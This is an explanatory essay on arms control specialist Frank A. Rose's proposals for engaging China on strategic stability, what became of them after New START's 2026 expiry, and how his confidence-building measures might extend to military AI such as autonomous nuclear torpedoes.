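# Frank A. Rose on confidence-building measures and military artificial intelligence

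## Who Frank Rose is and what he wrote about new military technologies

Frank A. Rose is an American arms control specialist and former government official who worked from 2018 to 2021 at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. There he argued that the United States should use talks, missile-launch notifications and agreed rules of conduct to bring China and newer kinds of weapons, mostly anti-satellite and cyber weapons, into arms control. In eight texts and public appearances between May 2018 and April 2020, he mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) twice, once when he listed it among the technologies that worried him and once when he chaired a panel and asked another speaker how arms control might take account of it. He did not propose a measure for military AI, meaning AI that armed forces use for anything from intelligence analysis to weapons that select targets, in any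 of the eight, so applying his ideas to military AI means extending them.

Rose came to the subject through missile defense and space. He worked on missile defense policy at the Pentagon and then for two House committees. In June 2009 he joined the State Department as deputy assistant secretary for space and defense policy, according to his CV (Brookings, *Frank A. Rose*). He became assistant secretary for arms control, verification and compliance in December 2014 and left government in January 2017. After some months at the Aerospace Corporation, he moved to Brookings in March 2018. From August 2021 to April 2024 he was principal deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US stockpile of nuclear warheads. He is now president of Chevalier Strategic Advisors, which advises on geopolitics and defense technology, according to his author page (Just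 Security, *Frank A. Rose*).

### The terms he used

A confidence-building measure is a step that lowers the risk of states misreading one another, and it need not limit any weapon. In 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles from land or submarines. The agreement did not change the size of either arsenal. A test launch can look much like an attack in its first minutes, and advance notice lets the other side tell the two apart.

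A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, usually without legal force. In *Russian and Chinese nuclear arsenals*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2018, Rose (2018) gave the example of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which aimed to prevent accidents between the American and Soviet navies, then operating at close quarters. He used the term loosely, since the agreement was a signed document, firmer than most norms, and he also classed the 1988 launch notifications as a norm. Two years later, in *Managing China's Rise in Outer Space*, Rose (2020) recommended "norms of behavior or confidence building measures" as if the two were interchangeable. For his purposes they nearly were, since he wanted both to reduce misperception and miscalculation.

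A binding treaty creates legal obligations for the states that join it. Rose's standard example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In July 2014 the State Department publicly declared that Russia was violating the treaty with a new cruise missile. The treaty's legal force gave Washington clear grounds for complaint, but diplomacy under two presidents failed to bring Russia back into compliance. Rose recounted this failure in *The end of an era?*, a Brookings article from February 2019. That month the United States gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal, and it left in August.

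Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. American and Soviet negotiators built inspections into START, the strategic arms treaty that the two countries signed in 1991. At a Brookings panel that Rose chaired in March 2019, published as Brookings' *The End of an Era?* (2019), Amy Woolf of the Congressional Research Service recalled that the inspections stopped when START expired in December 2009. Seven months later, Admiral Mike Mullen, then the senior US military officer, told senators how long he had gone without inspectors looking at Russian nuclear weapons. Hearings on the successor treaty, New START, had been going badly, and Woolf credited Mullen's remark with turning them around. Lynn Rusten, a former official who had worked on both treaties, told the panel that New START provided 18 on-site inspections a year, almost daily exchanges of data, and a right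 that START had lacked, to confirm the number of warheads deployed on a system.

The aim of all these tools is strategic stability, a condition in which rival nuclear powers have no incentive to strike first or to escalate to nuclear use. Woolf pointed out that the panelists had been using the term for almost an hour without defining it. She went back to a 1985 essay by the strategist Thomas Schelling, who tied stability to forces that can survive a first strike and hit back. She thought the idea had to be broader, because a state may respond today to a threat it expects in fifteen years.

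### AI in the 2018 texts

Rose's clearest statement about AI is also his earliest at Brookings. In *Meet Frank Rose, new senior fellow in the Foreign Policy Program*, Branca (2018) asked him in May of that year to name the most important issue of the day. He named disruptive technologies, "whether it be artificial intelligence, hypersonic weapons, or advances in biotechnology." He planned to study global strategic stability, which "new technologies such as cyber, space, and artificial intelligence" were affecting. In a related project, he planned to examine whether there were "rules of the road or norms of behavior" that could help manage new technologies internationally.

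In planning those two projects, Rose was in effect asking whether norms could help manage AI, which is the closest he came to proposing such norms. But he was describing work he had not yet done, in a short interview introducing him as a new colleague, and he did not say what the norms would require.

Rose did not mention AI when he made recommendations six weeks later, in his June testimony to the subcommittee. He said that strategic stability no longer followed the Cold War pattern of two states and one weapon, and he named counterspace weapons (those that attack satellites and the systems supporting them) and offensive cyber weapons as the added capabilities. He called for norms in "emerging domains such as outer space and cyber" because irresponsible behavior is hard to identify if nobody has defined it, and because norms can reduce the risk of accidental conflict, though he added that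 they were not a panacea.

Only one phrase in the testimony could be read to include AI. Rose wanted American talks with Russia and with China to cover counterspace and cyber weapons "and other emerging technology issues." That phrase could also include hypersonic missiles and much else, so it is weak evidence of anything he had in mind for AI in particular.

In the testimony, Rose came closest to discussing military autonomy when he described a Russian nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo with intercontinental range. He took the description from the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy and judged that Russia had designed the torpedo to get past future American missile defenses. He raised it again in his February 2019 article and in a question to Rusten in March. Each time, the issue was whether New START would cover a new way of delivering a nuclear warhead, and he did not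 discuss which decisions the torpedo might make without human input.

### AI at the March 2019 panel

In his February 2019 article, Rose looked beyond the INF Treaty to what might replace the whole US–Russian framework. He wrote that a new framework would have to cover new actors, such as China, and emerging technologies, such as space and cyber. In the meantime, he wanted senior-level talks with Russia, a three-way discussion that included China, and an extension of New START to gain time.

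In his testimony on space the next month, *Statement of the Honorable Frank A. Rose* (Rose, 2019), Rose illustrated what he meant by norms. China had destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 test, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris larger than 10 centimeters in orbit. The United Nations approved guidelines on limiting debris the same year. They had no legal force, yet several countries wrote them into domestic law, and Rose believed they had helped build a strong norm against tests of that kind. He also described a simple confidence-building measure from his time at the State Department. The United States had been sending China warnings of possible satellite collisions through the Chinese foreign ministry. In 2015 the two countries set up a direct link between the American military center that tracked objects in orbit and an institute in Beijing, so that the warnings would arrive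 sooner. Asked at the hearing about China's anti-satellite program, Rose told the U.S. House committee that the response should combine norms, satellites that can keep working under threat, and the ability to respond to an attack. He also wanted cooperation with Russia and China where interests overlapped.

AI came up again at the panel on 22 March, nine days after that testimony, when Rose remarked that the discussion had so far neglected new technologies "like cyber, outer space, artificial intelligence," which many writers believed were affecting nuclear calculations. He then asked Michaela Dodge of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, whether strategic arms control could be effective without considering these technologies, and how she would incorporate them into future agreements.

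Dodge was doubtful. "We have to start from scratch with artificial intelligence," she said, because governments had developed neither the language nor a shared understanding for it, whereas space had at least some precedents. She thought the United States could either link the new technologies in negotiations to other issues that Russia and China care about, or build up its own capabilities until the other side grew worried enough to talk. Dodge has since come to oppose AI arms control altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) begin with AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which they say is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it.

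Rusten and Woolf were more open to the kind of measures Rose favored elsewhere. Rusten said that not every problem needed formal arms control and that transparency or norms might help with cyber weapons, although verification would be hard. Woolf wanted people to think of "cooperative threat management," in which rivals first share information and concerns. She said that nuclear arms control had begun that way decades earlier and that its practitioners had forgotten this. Rose agreed with Rusten that nobody could treat nuclear issues as separate from "the space and cyber issue," but he did not mention AI there, though he had raised it himself a few minutes earlier.

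The transcript lists under Rose's name a long argument that is almost certainly Pranay Vaddi's. Vaddi was the panelist from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The speaker argues that governments must understand these technologies before negotiating limits on them, and admits to bafflement "when a 20-year-old comes and talks to us about AI." He says he cannot fit such things into a framework like New START, and suggests limiting the worrying results of their use instead. The entry opens with the words "Pranay, just briefly," which is a moderator calling on Vaddi. The rest reads as Vaddi's reply, and the transcriber seems to have missed the change of speaker. Rose's next entry begins with "Great" and moves on to a new question, as he did after other people's answers.

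### From August 2019 onward

On 2 August 2019, the day the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty took effect, Rose explained the treaty's end in the Brookings podcast *Will the INF Treaty's demise kick-start a new arms race?* (2019). He argued that the old framework had failed to adapt to new actors like China and to new technologies, namely advanced cruise and ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and offensive cyber systems.

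The same technologies appear in the article that gives his program for China most compactly, Brookings' *Bringing China into the fold on arms control and strategic stability issues*, from later in 2019. Rose suggested six steps there:

- bilateral talks on strategic stability;
- a system for notifying each other before missile launches;
- an invitation for China to observe a New START inspection;
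- a communications link between the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and a Chinese counterpart;
- bilateral norms for outer space;
- wider talks, either with Russia and China or among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

Rose presented these measures as groundwork for bringing China into a later agreement, "especially regarding emerging technologies." Only the one on space norms deals with a particular new technology. The missile notifications and the New START visit concern nuclear forces, and the talks could cover anything the parties agreed to discuss.

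Brookings was already discussing military AI by then. In October 2019 its Foreign Policy program, where Rose worked, began a US–China dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. It is a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts and former officials. Rose's next paper on China, in April 2020, was about space and did not discuss AI. It covered debris, large constellations of small satellites, and ways to attack satellites, from jamming and cyberattack to interceptor missiles. Rose urged Washington to restart the space security talks it had last held with Beijing in 2016, and he suggested a multilateral ban or limit on further events that create debris.

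Rose mentions AI when he surveys changes in the world or questions someone else, but not when he says what governments should do. One likely reason is his own experience. He had chaired the American side of the first space security talks with China, in May 2016, and he could point to a working link and a set of UN guidelines. He had nothing comparable to build on for AI, as Dodge had told him from the stage.

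He has continued to speak and write about defense since then. In December 2020 he gave a talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on the future of the arms control regime. His Defense One author page, *Frank A. Rose*, lists four more recent articles. Judging by their titles and summaries, they deal with depleted stocks of missile interceptors, Pentagon reform, immigrants in national defense, and cuts to federal research partnerships with universities. None of the titles or summaries mentions AI, but this is only weak evidence that the articles don't discuss it, and it doesn't show what he now thinks of AI arms control.

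## Why Rose wanted talks with China before a treaty

On 10 April 2019, Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, told senators that the Trump administration wanted to include China in New START (Wu, 2019, *Trilateral arms control initiative*). The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In his Brookings article on China later that year, Rose called including China "the right objective" but found the plan for achieving it lacking. He wanted to start with talks and small practical measures while keeping New START in force and modernizing American nuclear forces. He was right that China would not join New START, but he underestimated how fast its arsenal would grow.

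### A framework built for two countries

In his February 2019 Brookings article, Rose called the end of the INF Treaty "a symptom of a much larger problem," the collapse of the whole US–Russian framework. The treaty bound two countries while others built the missiles it banned. Russia had complained about this, and in 2004 and 2005 it proposed that both countries withdraw together. Rose thought the complaint was valid, though he blamed Russia for violating the treaty. In the August Brookings podcast, he compared the INF case to the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in the early 2000s. Washington had left that treaty because it prevented effective defenses against missiles from newer powers.

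Even if all of this is true, the INF Treaty may have failed because Russia broke it. Three months after Rose's February article, Dodge (2019) argued in *New START and the Future of U.S. National Security* that arms control needs a willing partner and that Russia was not a trustworthy one. Weaver (2025), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, counts at least nine arms control agreements that Russia has violated under Vladimir Putin. If bad faith was the problem, adding China and new technologies to the next agreement would not fix it. Rose partly conceded this on the podcast, where he doubted that Russia had ever intended to return to compliance.

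Two later papers suggest that both explanations are partly true. Zhao (2020), writing from the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center in Beijing, said in *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China* that China's refusal to get involved had contributed to the treaty's end. He wrote that Moscow would have had one less reason to build the missile if Beijing had addressed Russian concerns in the mid-2000s. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Toward Trilateral Arms Control*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, also thought that Russia built it partly to counter China. Neither paper cites Rose. The treaty's narrow membership helps explain why Russia wanted to be rid of it, but not why Russia cheated when it could have withdrawn openly, as the United States had done with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

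### Why New START was the wrong treaty for China

Rose thought any future framework had to include China. Even if Russia had returned to compliance with the INF Treaty, he pointed out, China could still have deployed thousands of intermediate-range missiles. But he did not want China in New START, because Chinese officials had ruled out joining and the arsenals were too unequal. China had about 290 warheads in 2019, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026).

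Kroenig and Massa argued that this inequality would make a treaty hard to negotiate. Fixing the existing numbers would suit Washington, but China would almost certainly refuse, partly because of its memory of "unequal treaties" with Western powers. An equal limit for all three would either permit a large Chinese buildup or require the United States and Russia to cut to China's level. They considered having the United States and Russia write a second, lower cap into their next treaty, to take effect only if China agreed to a verifiable freeze. They also considered having all three countries stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. China probably had enough plutonium for 400 warheads, and at most 800, so a halt would limit its arsenal without anyone having to count warheads, but China had previously declined to join one.

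Zhao answered that the inequality depends on what one counts. He added launchers for land-based intermediate-range missiles, where China is strong, to long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. On that count, each of the three countries had roughly 600, so a single equal ceiling could cover them all. This doesn't support putting China into New START, which left out intermediate-range missiles, but it weakens the assumption that the arsenals were too unequal for any treaty. Still, Zhao saw "no chance" that Beijing would change its views within a year, and he expected legally binding treaties only "far down the road."

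### How China's arsenal has grown since 2019

Delaying a treaty was easier to defend if China's arsenal was going to stay small. Rose wrote that there was "no evidence" that China sought to match the United States or move beyond a "minimum deterrent," a force just large enough to retaliate. But in May 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, had predicted that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade. Rose replied that China had the means to expand, but that its decision would depend on whether it still believed it could retaliate after an attack. He expected Beijing to watch American missile defenses especially closely.

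Ashley's prediction came true sooner than he expected. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put the stockpile at about 620 warheads, more than twice Zhang's figure for 2019. The Pentagon's estimates rose more steeply, from the "low-200s" in 2020 to over 600 in 2024, though it says production has since slowed. Choi (2026), in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, reported that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also estimates 620, but this is not independent confirmation, because Kristensen and Korda also wrote SIPRI's chapter, *World nuclear forces* (2026).

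China's warhead total is uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's figure only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to new silos, and they have not seen widespread loading of missiles there. Satellite images clearly show the 320 silos that China has built in three desert fields since March 2020.

Construction began only after Rose's article, which partly excuses him. But Zhang, who works from Chinese-language sources, traces the scale of the new force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16, so the plan probably existed when Rose wrote, though little of it was visible. Although his sentence described the public evidence fairly, it was a poor guide to what came next.

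It is harder to say whether China has left "minimum deterrence." Its white paper of November 2025 still promises a force "at the minimum level required for national security," as Liang (2026) reported, but Beijing has never said how large that is, so almost any number of warheads would fit. Rose's remark about parity has proved more accurate. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the expansion will produce parity. The Pentagon once projected 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, which would still be less than half the current American stockpile.

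Zhang also supports Rose's account of China's motives. He thinks China is applying its old strategy to a new main adversary, and that the eventual size of its force will depend heavily on American missile defenses and on weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles before launch. Zhao now gives more weight to politics. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarizes a recent essay in which he attributes the buildup largely to a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was encouraging American assertiveness. Restraint in missile defense could slow the buildup if Zhang is right, but would probably do less if Zhao is.

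### How long engagement takes

"Realistically, nothing happens quickly with the Chinese in this area," Rose wrote. He thought engagement needed constant attention over a long period, and he saw little sign that the Trump administration had prepared before announcing its aim.

Americans had already spent years trying to engage China, however. In 2020, CGSR, a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reviewed unofficial nuclear talks between American and Chinese experts. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, had spent about $5 million on them over 15 years. It stopped funding them in 2019 because Chinese participation was falling and Beijing would not agree to official talks. Rose was urging more engagement that same year. The failure of the unofficial talks makes it hard to believe that only persistence was missing, but it doesn't refute Rose, who had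 in mind a sustained government effort rather than unofficial workshops.

Zhao thought the problem was the US offer. He said Beijing suspected the White House of using China as an excuse to end New START and of wanting limits only on Chinese weapons. More meetings would not have removed that suspicion unless the United States also offered some restraint of its own.

Rose discussed the question with the Chinese specialists Yao Yunzhu and Li Bin in October 2020. By then, China had explicitly rejected calls to join US–Russian negotiations, according to the announcement for Brookings' *Arms control and strategic stability*. American and Chinese officials met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In February 2026,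 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, again refused to join negotiations "at this stage" and repeated that the two largest nuclear powers must cut their arsenals first.

China's position may have begun to change. On 19 November 2026, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi's statement left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would engage in arms control. This omission is weak evidence of a new policy, and the joint statement contained no steps toward limiting weapons. Still, the announcement came less than two months after Xi's state visit, during which Trump pressed for three-way talks, as The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026) reported. The dialogue resulted more from summit diplomacy than from the slow preparation Rose thought necessary.

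### What became of the six proposals

Rose admitted that some of his six steps might prove unachievable. Seven years later, most have led to little.

| Rose's proposal in 2019 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Bilateral strategic stability talks | One official meeting on nuclear arms control, in November 2023, and quiet contacts in 2026 about alleged Chinese nuclear testing |
| Bilateral notification before missile launches | China gave notice of one long-range missile test, in September 2024 |
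| An invitation to observe a New START inspection | The treaty expired in February 2026, so the chance has gone |
| A link between the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and a Chinese counterpart | No public sign of one |
| Bilateral norms for outer space | No public sign of an agreement |
| Trilateral talks with Russia and China, or talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council | The three presidents announced a dialogue in November 2026; the five powers have held talks since 2010 |

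The closest thing to a success came in 2024, when China told the United States, France and others before it fired an intercontinental missile from Hainan, though it did not tell Japan or the Philippines. Kristensen and colleagues describe the notice as a surprise. It shows that Beijing can give notice when it chooses, but one notice falls well short of the standing arrangement Rose wanted.

Zhao and the Atlantic Council brief recommended several of the same steps as Rose, and Zhao explained more fully how an inspection visit might help. In his view, Chinese officials and experts tended toward secrecy and doubted that arms control could make China safer. He thought that watching two rivals inspect each other's forces would show them that arms control could work, so he would not have asked China for transparency in return. Kroenig and Massa added pledges not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear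 command systems and not to interfere with satellites that detect missile launches. Zhao also wanted joint working groups on new technologies, including AI and autonomous weapons, which Rose's list did not include.

Talks can also go on for years without progress, as Daryl Kimball argues in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He calls the Shenzhen announcement "useful but woefully insufficient" and notes that the five-power talks have produced no tangible results on arms control in 16 years. He wants the five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces to improve the conditions for negotiation. His objection applies to Rose, who proposed talks among the five when such talks had already been going on for nine years and did not say why new ones would achieve more. Launch notices and a direct link between risk reduction centers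 would be worth having even without a treaty, because they reduce the chance of a false alarm. But in his article Rose justified them mainly as preparation for a larger agreement, and they have not yet led to one.

### Deterrence alongside dialogue

Rose wanted the United States to pursue talks while strengthening its military. He supported going ahead with its new missile submarine, bomber, nuclear cruise missile and intercontinental missile. He also wanted it to protect its satellites and computer networks better, put more air- and sea-launched strike weapons in Asia, and maintain its alliances. He was skeptical about ground-launched missiles in the region because he doubted that any ally would accept them, and he recalled how controversial even a defensive missile system had been in South Korea.

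Rose's reasoning was partly about Congress. In September 2018 Senator Robert Menendez, a leading Democrat, warned that bipartisan support for nuclear modernization was tied to arms control with Russia. Rose therefore saw New START as a way to keep the modernization program funded. Rose (2020), in *Deterrence, Modernization, and Alliance Cohesion*, explicitly paired a five-year extension of the treaty with a commitment from both parties in Congress to keep paying for new weapons.

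Kroenig and Massa likewise expected modernization to let Washington negotiate from strength. Zhao thought military pressure would backfire. If the United States deployed new intermediate-range missiles in Asia to force a negotiation, as it had in Europe in the 1980s, China would be more likely to deploy more missiles of its own. This criticism applies less to Rose, who had doubts about ground-launched missiles, but Beijing might well react the same way to the air- and sea-launched weapons he preferred.

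A bigger gap in Rose's plan is that none of his six proposals deals with American missile defenses, which he believed strongly influenced Chinese nuclear decisions. When he wrote about a possible treaty with Russia, he listed limits on missile defense among the demands that Washington found unacceptable at the time. Kroenig and Massa were more willing to name possible concessions, such as allowing China one extra offensive missile for every four interceptors the United States deployed, or acknowledging that each country is vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

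American policy has since moved the other way. Liang reported that the defense act Trump signed in December 2025 removed an assurance that the United States would rely on deterrence, not missile defense, against large nuclear powers. Without some concession on this point, it is hard to see what China would gain from the framework Rose was preparing.

### Extending New START to buy time

Rose preferred to start with talks, but he had not given up on binding treaties. In February 2019 he urged Washington to extend New START, which was due to expire two years later, to "buy time" for a new framework. Russia was complying with the treaty, which gave the United States information about Russian forces that it might not otherwise have. He thought a replacement was out of reach for the moment because Russia would demand limits on missile defense, space and conventional strike weapons, relations were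 at their worst since the Cold War, and he doubted that the administration had the right negotiators. In 2020 he added that an extension should come with a formal US–Russian mechanism for addressing each side's strategic concerns. Klotz (2020) argued for extension a month later in *The Military Case for Extending the New START Agreement*.

Others wanted to use the extension as leverage. The Hudson Institute's *Sino-Russian ties imperil strategic arms control* held that in 2019 it would have made sense to get Moscow's agreement to negotiate a wider treaty before extending New START. When the United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, Geller and Heinrichs (2021), in *Extending New START Makes U.S. Nuclear Modernization Imperative*, complained that the United States had received "not a single reform" in return. But the Trump administration had withheld an extension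 throughout 2020 and still failed to bring China in.

The extension provided the time Rose wanted, but the governments did not use it to reach a new agreement. American and Russian officials met three times for strategic stability talks before the United States broke them off over the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

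The United States had reasons to hesitate over Putin's offer. It did not include verification, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. Weaver opposed accepting the offer because the United States now faced the likelihood of two nuclear peers. Russia says it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does, but neither country is legally required to.

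The day after the treaty expired, the American arms control official Thomas DiNanno said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate," RFE/RL reported. Rose had made much the same point about new actors in 2019, but he wanted to keep the treaty until there was a replacement, while DiNanno was defending letting the treaty expire. Ten months later, Kimball notes, the United States has still not opened negotiations with Russia or China.

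## How his measures would apply to military AI

Rose did not apply his measures to military AI in any of his Brookings texts, so the comparison rests on other analysts' work. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre came closest to his approach in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They looked for steps short of arms control that could prevent accidental war, and like Rose they took the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model. They do not cite him, and neither do Megan Lamberth and Scharre in their later work on verification, or the members of Brookings' dialogue with Tsinghua University in their articles about it. All of them were probably drawing on the same Cold War precedents.

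Russia's nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo, known as Status-6 or Poseidon, which Rose did discuss, makes a good test case. If one lost contact with its operators and strayed into another state's waters during a crisis, a coastal state that detected it could not tell whether Russia had sent it there or it had malfunctioned. Horowitz and Scharre warn that crossing a border can seem escalatory even if nobody fires, and that operators cannot recall a vehicle after losing contact with it.

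### Talks

Rose wanted regular official talks on strategic stability, like those he had led with China on space. Talks on AI would have to begin by defining terms, because the two sides lack a common vocabulary, as Dodge told him in 2019. For the torpedo, other governments would first need to learn what Russia means by "autonomous," which decisions the torpedo makes without human input, and what it does when it loses contact.

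American and Chinese experts have worked on such questions in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue since October 2019. Rose worked in the Brookings program that ran it, but Brookings' published accounts do not mention him, so there is no evidence that he took part. By early 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the participants agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and follow the laws of war. They had also started a glossary with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems." They compared the definitions their governments had already published rather than negotiating shared ones. This work is modest, but without it two governments could sign the same commitment and interpret it differently.

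Official talks have gone less well. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed a dialogue on AI in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former US official who takes part in the unofficial dialogue, called the Biden administration's one attempt "shambolic". He said the two sides arrived unprepared and with different expectations about the agenda and the results. Rose had made the same complaint about the plan to bring China into New START. The Geneva meeting supports him on this point, though better preparation might not have produced an agreement either.

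Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 to resume official talks, and in September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," using Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said that both countries had agreed to the term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But the Chinese statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue."

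A bigger problem is that these talks may have little to do with weapons. Hass thought AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure worried both governments most, and his colleague R. David Edelman added bioterrorism. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). None of these topics would lead naturally to a discussion of nuclear torpedoes, and Russia, which is building one, is not a party to the talks.

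Even in talks confined to military AI, governments would have to decide which dangers to discuss first. Sisson points out that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-related military crisis is, so governments cannot simply rank the risks. They could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese participants who replied to her, preferred the second approach, while also watching for immature technologies that might advance suddenly.

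### Notifications and crisis links

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Rose wanted two similar things from China: advance notice of missile launches and a link between risk reduction centers. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who also replied to Sisson, has proposed close equivalents for AI. Under his proposal, the United States and China would notify each other of exercises involving drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and share safety lessons afterward. They would also agree on standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform did something its operators had not intended.

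Only the second proposal would help with the stray torpedo. A state can announce a missile test because it has planned one, and the other side can check the notice against what its satellites detect. A malfunction is unplanned, so Russia could not announce it in advance. It would have to call during the incident and say that it had lost contact with the torpedo and had not ordered it into those waters.

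Such a call could prevent a disaster, but Russia might be reluctant or unable to make it. If the torpedo is out of contact, its operators may not know where it is. Reporting the loss would reveal a failure in a weapon that depends on staying hidden. The coastal state might not believe the report, since a government planning an attack could say the same thing. Sun wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a failure from a hostile act, but he does not explain how these would work. Kahl adds that AI can forge messages. He wants both governments to promise not to fake official communications, and to agree on ways of verifying text and voices.

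The United States and China announced an AI incident channel in September 2026. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what information the two sides would share. Bessent still described the channel as a plan on 10 November. A week later, public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There is no public sign that the channel has begun operating.

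The channel also seems to be for a different kind of emergency. Bessent spoke of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's AI models, which suggests harm caused by a powerful model more than a weapon going astray. Another agreement from the same summit may be more useful for military accidents. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

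Neither arrangement will help much if officials first use it in an emergency. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" beforehand. Rose thought much the same about engagement with China in general.

### Inspection

Inspection is the hardest of Rose's measures to apply to military AI. He wanted to invite China to watch a New START inspection, in which inspectors looked at physical objects such as missiles, bombers and warheads. Inspectors could count Russia's torpedoes in the same way, but counting them would not show how a torpedo behaves after it loses contact.

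Lamberth and Scharre (2023) explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the relevant behavior depends on software, so a weapon with advanced software can look just like one without it. An observer may be able to see an autonomous vehicle's sensors, but not the algorithm that interprets what they detect. Kahl adds that armed forces and civilians can use the same software, so even finding an AI system would not show that it had a military purpose.

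Russia could let inspectors read the torpedo's code, but they might then learn how to evade or mislead it. Even if a government accepted this risk, its rival could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Updating code is much quicker than building a missile. Lamberth and Scharre suggest using devices that continuously check for changes, or storing the essential code in hardware that nobody can rewrite. Continuous monitoring would require new technology and unusual openness. It could also cause a false alarm if a state made an innocent update just before a conflict and its rivals mistook it for cheating. New methods might one day let a state prove how its software behaves without revealing the code.

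Another approach is to limit weapons by features that outsiders can see. If governments feared swarms of small autonomous attack drones, Lamberth and Scharre suggest, they could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Cold War negotiators did something similar when they limited whole classes of missiles, because checking which ones carried nuclear warheads would have been harder. A treaty could likewise ban all large, long-range nuclear torpedoes, whether or not they were autonomous. This would avoid the software problem, but Russia would have to give up the weapon and would surely want something in return.

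Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful about controlling the advanced chips used to train large AI models. Such controls could limit who develops the most capable systems, but running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it. Chip controls would therefore probably do little to restrict the AI in a torpedo's guidance system.

Xiao Qian, another Chinese participant in the Brookings dialogue, points out that no binding international treaty governs AI. There is therefore no inspection system to assess, but analysts have proposed more limited kinds of openness. Kahl proposes that the United States and China exchange the principles and procedures they use to test military AI, but not the code. Horowitz and Scharre considered whether states should publish such procedures, and noted that this might help an adversary build better weapons. That is a serious objection for a conventional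 drone, but most coastal states would presumably accept a more effective nuclear torpedo if it was less likely to strike by mistake.

### Norms

Rose could cite the UN guidelines on debris as standards for space. Several of Horowitz and Scharre's proposals would set similar standards for autonomous weapons. The two offered their proposals as ideas for further study and gave the drawbacks of each.

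| Proposed measure | Main drawback | Effect on the stray torpedo |
|---|---|---|
| An "autonomous incidents agreement" with rules for how uncrewed systems behave near other states' forces | States may break rules that put their own weapons at a disadvantage | Could require it to stop or turn back when it loses contact |
| Markings or radio signals that show how autonomous a system is | States may send false signals, and observers may misread true ones | Little, since it depends on staying hidden |
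| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Governments would find it hardest to agree on disputed areas, where the danger is greatest | Would make the intrusion a clear violation, but would not prevent a malfunction |
| Human control over every nuclear launch decision | Rules out automatic retaliation, which some states may want | Covers the launch, but probably not a navigation error afterward |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, aircraft or other recoverable platforms | Some states may think they need such platforms to survive a first strike | Depends on whether it can return to base |

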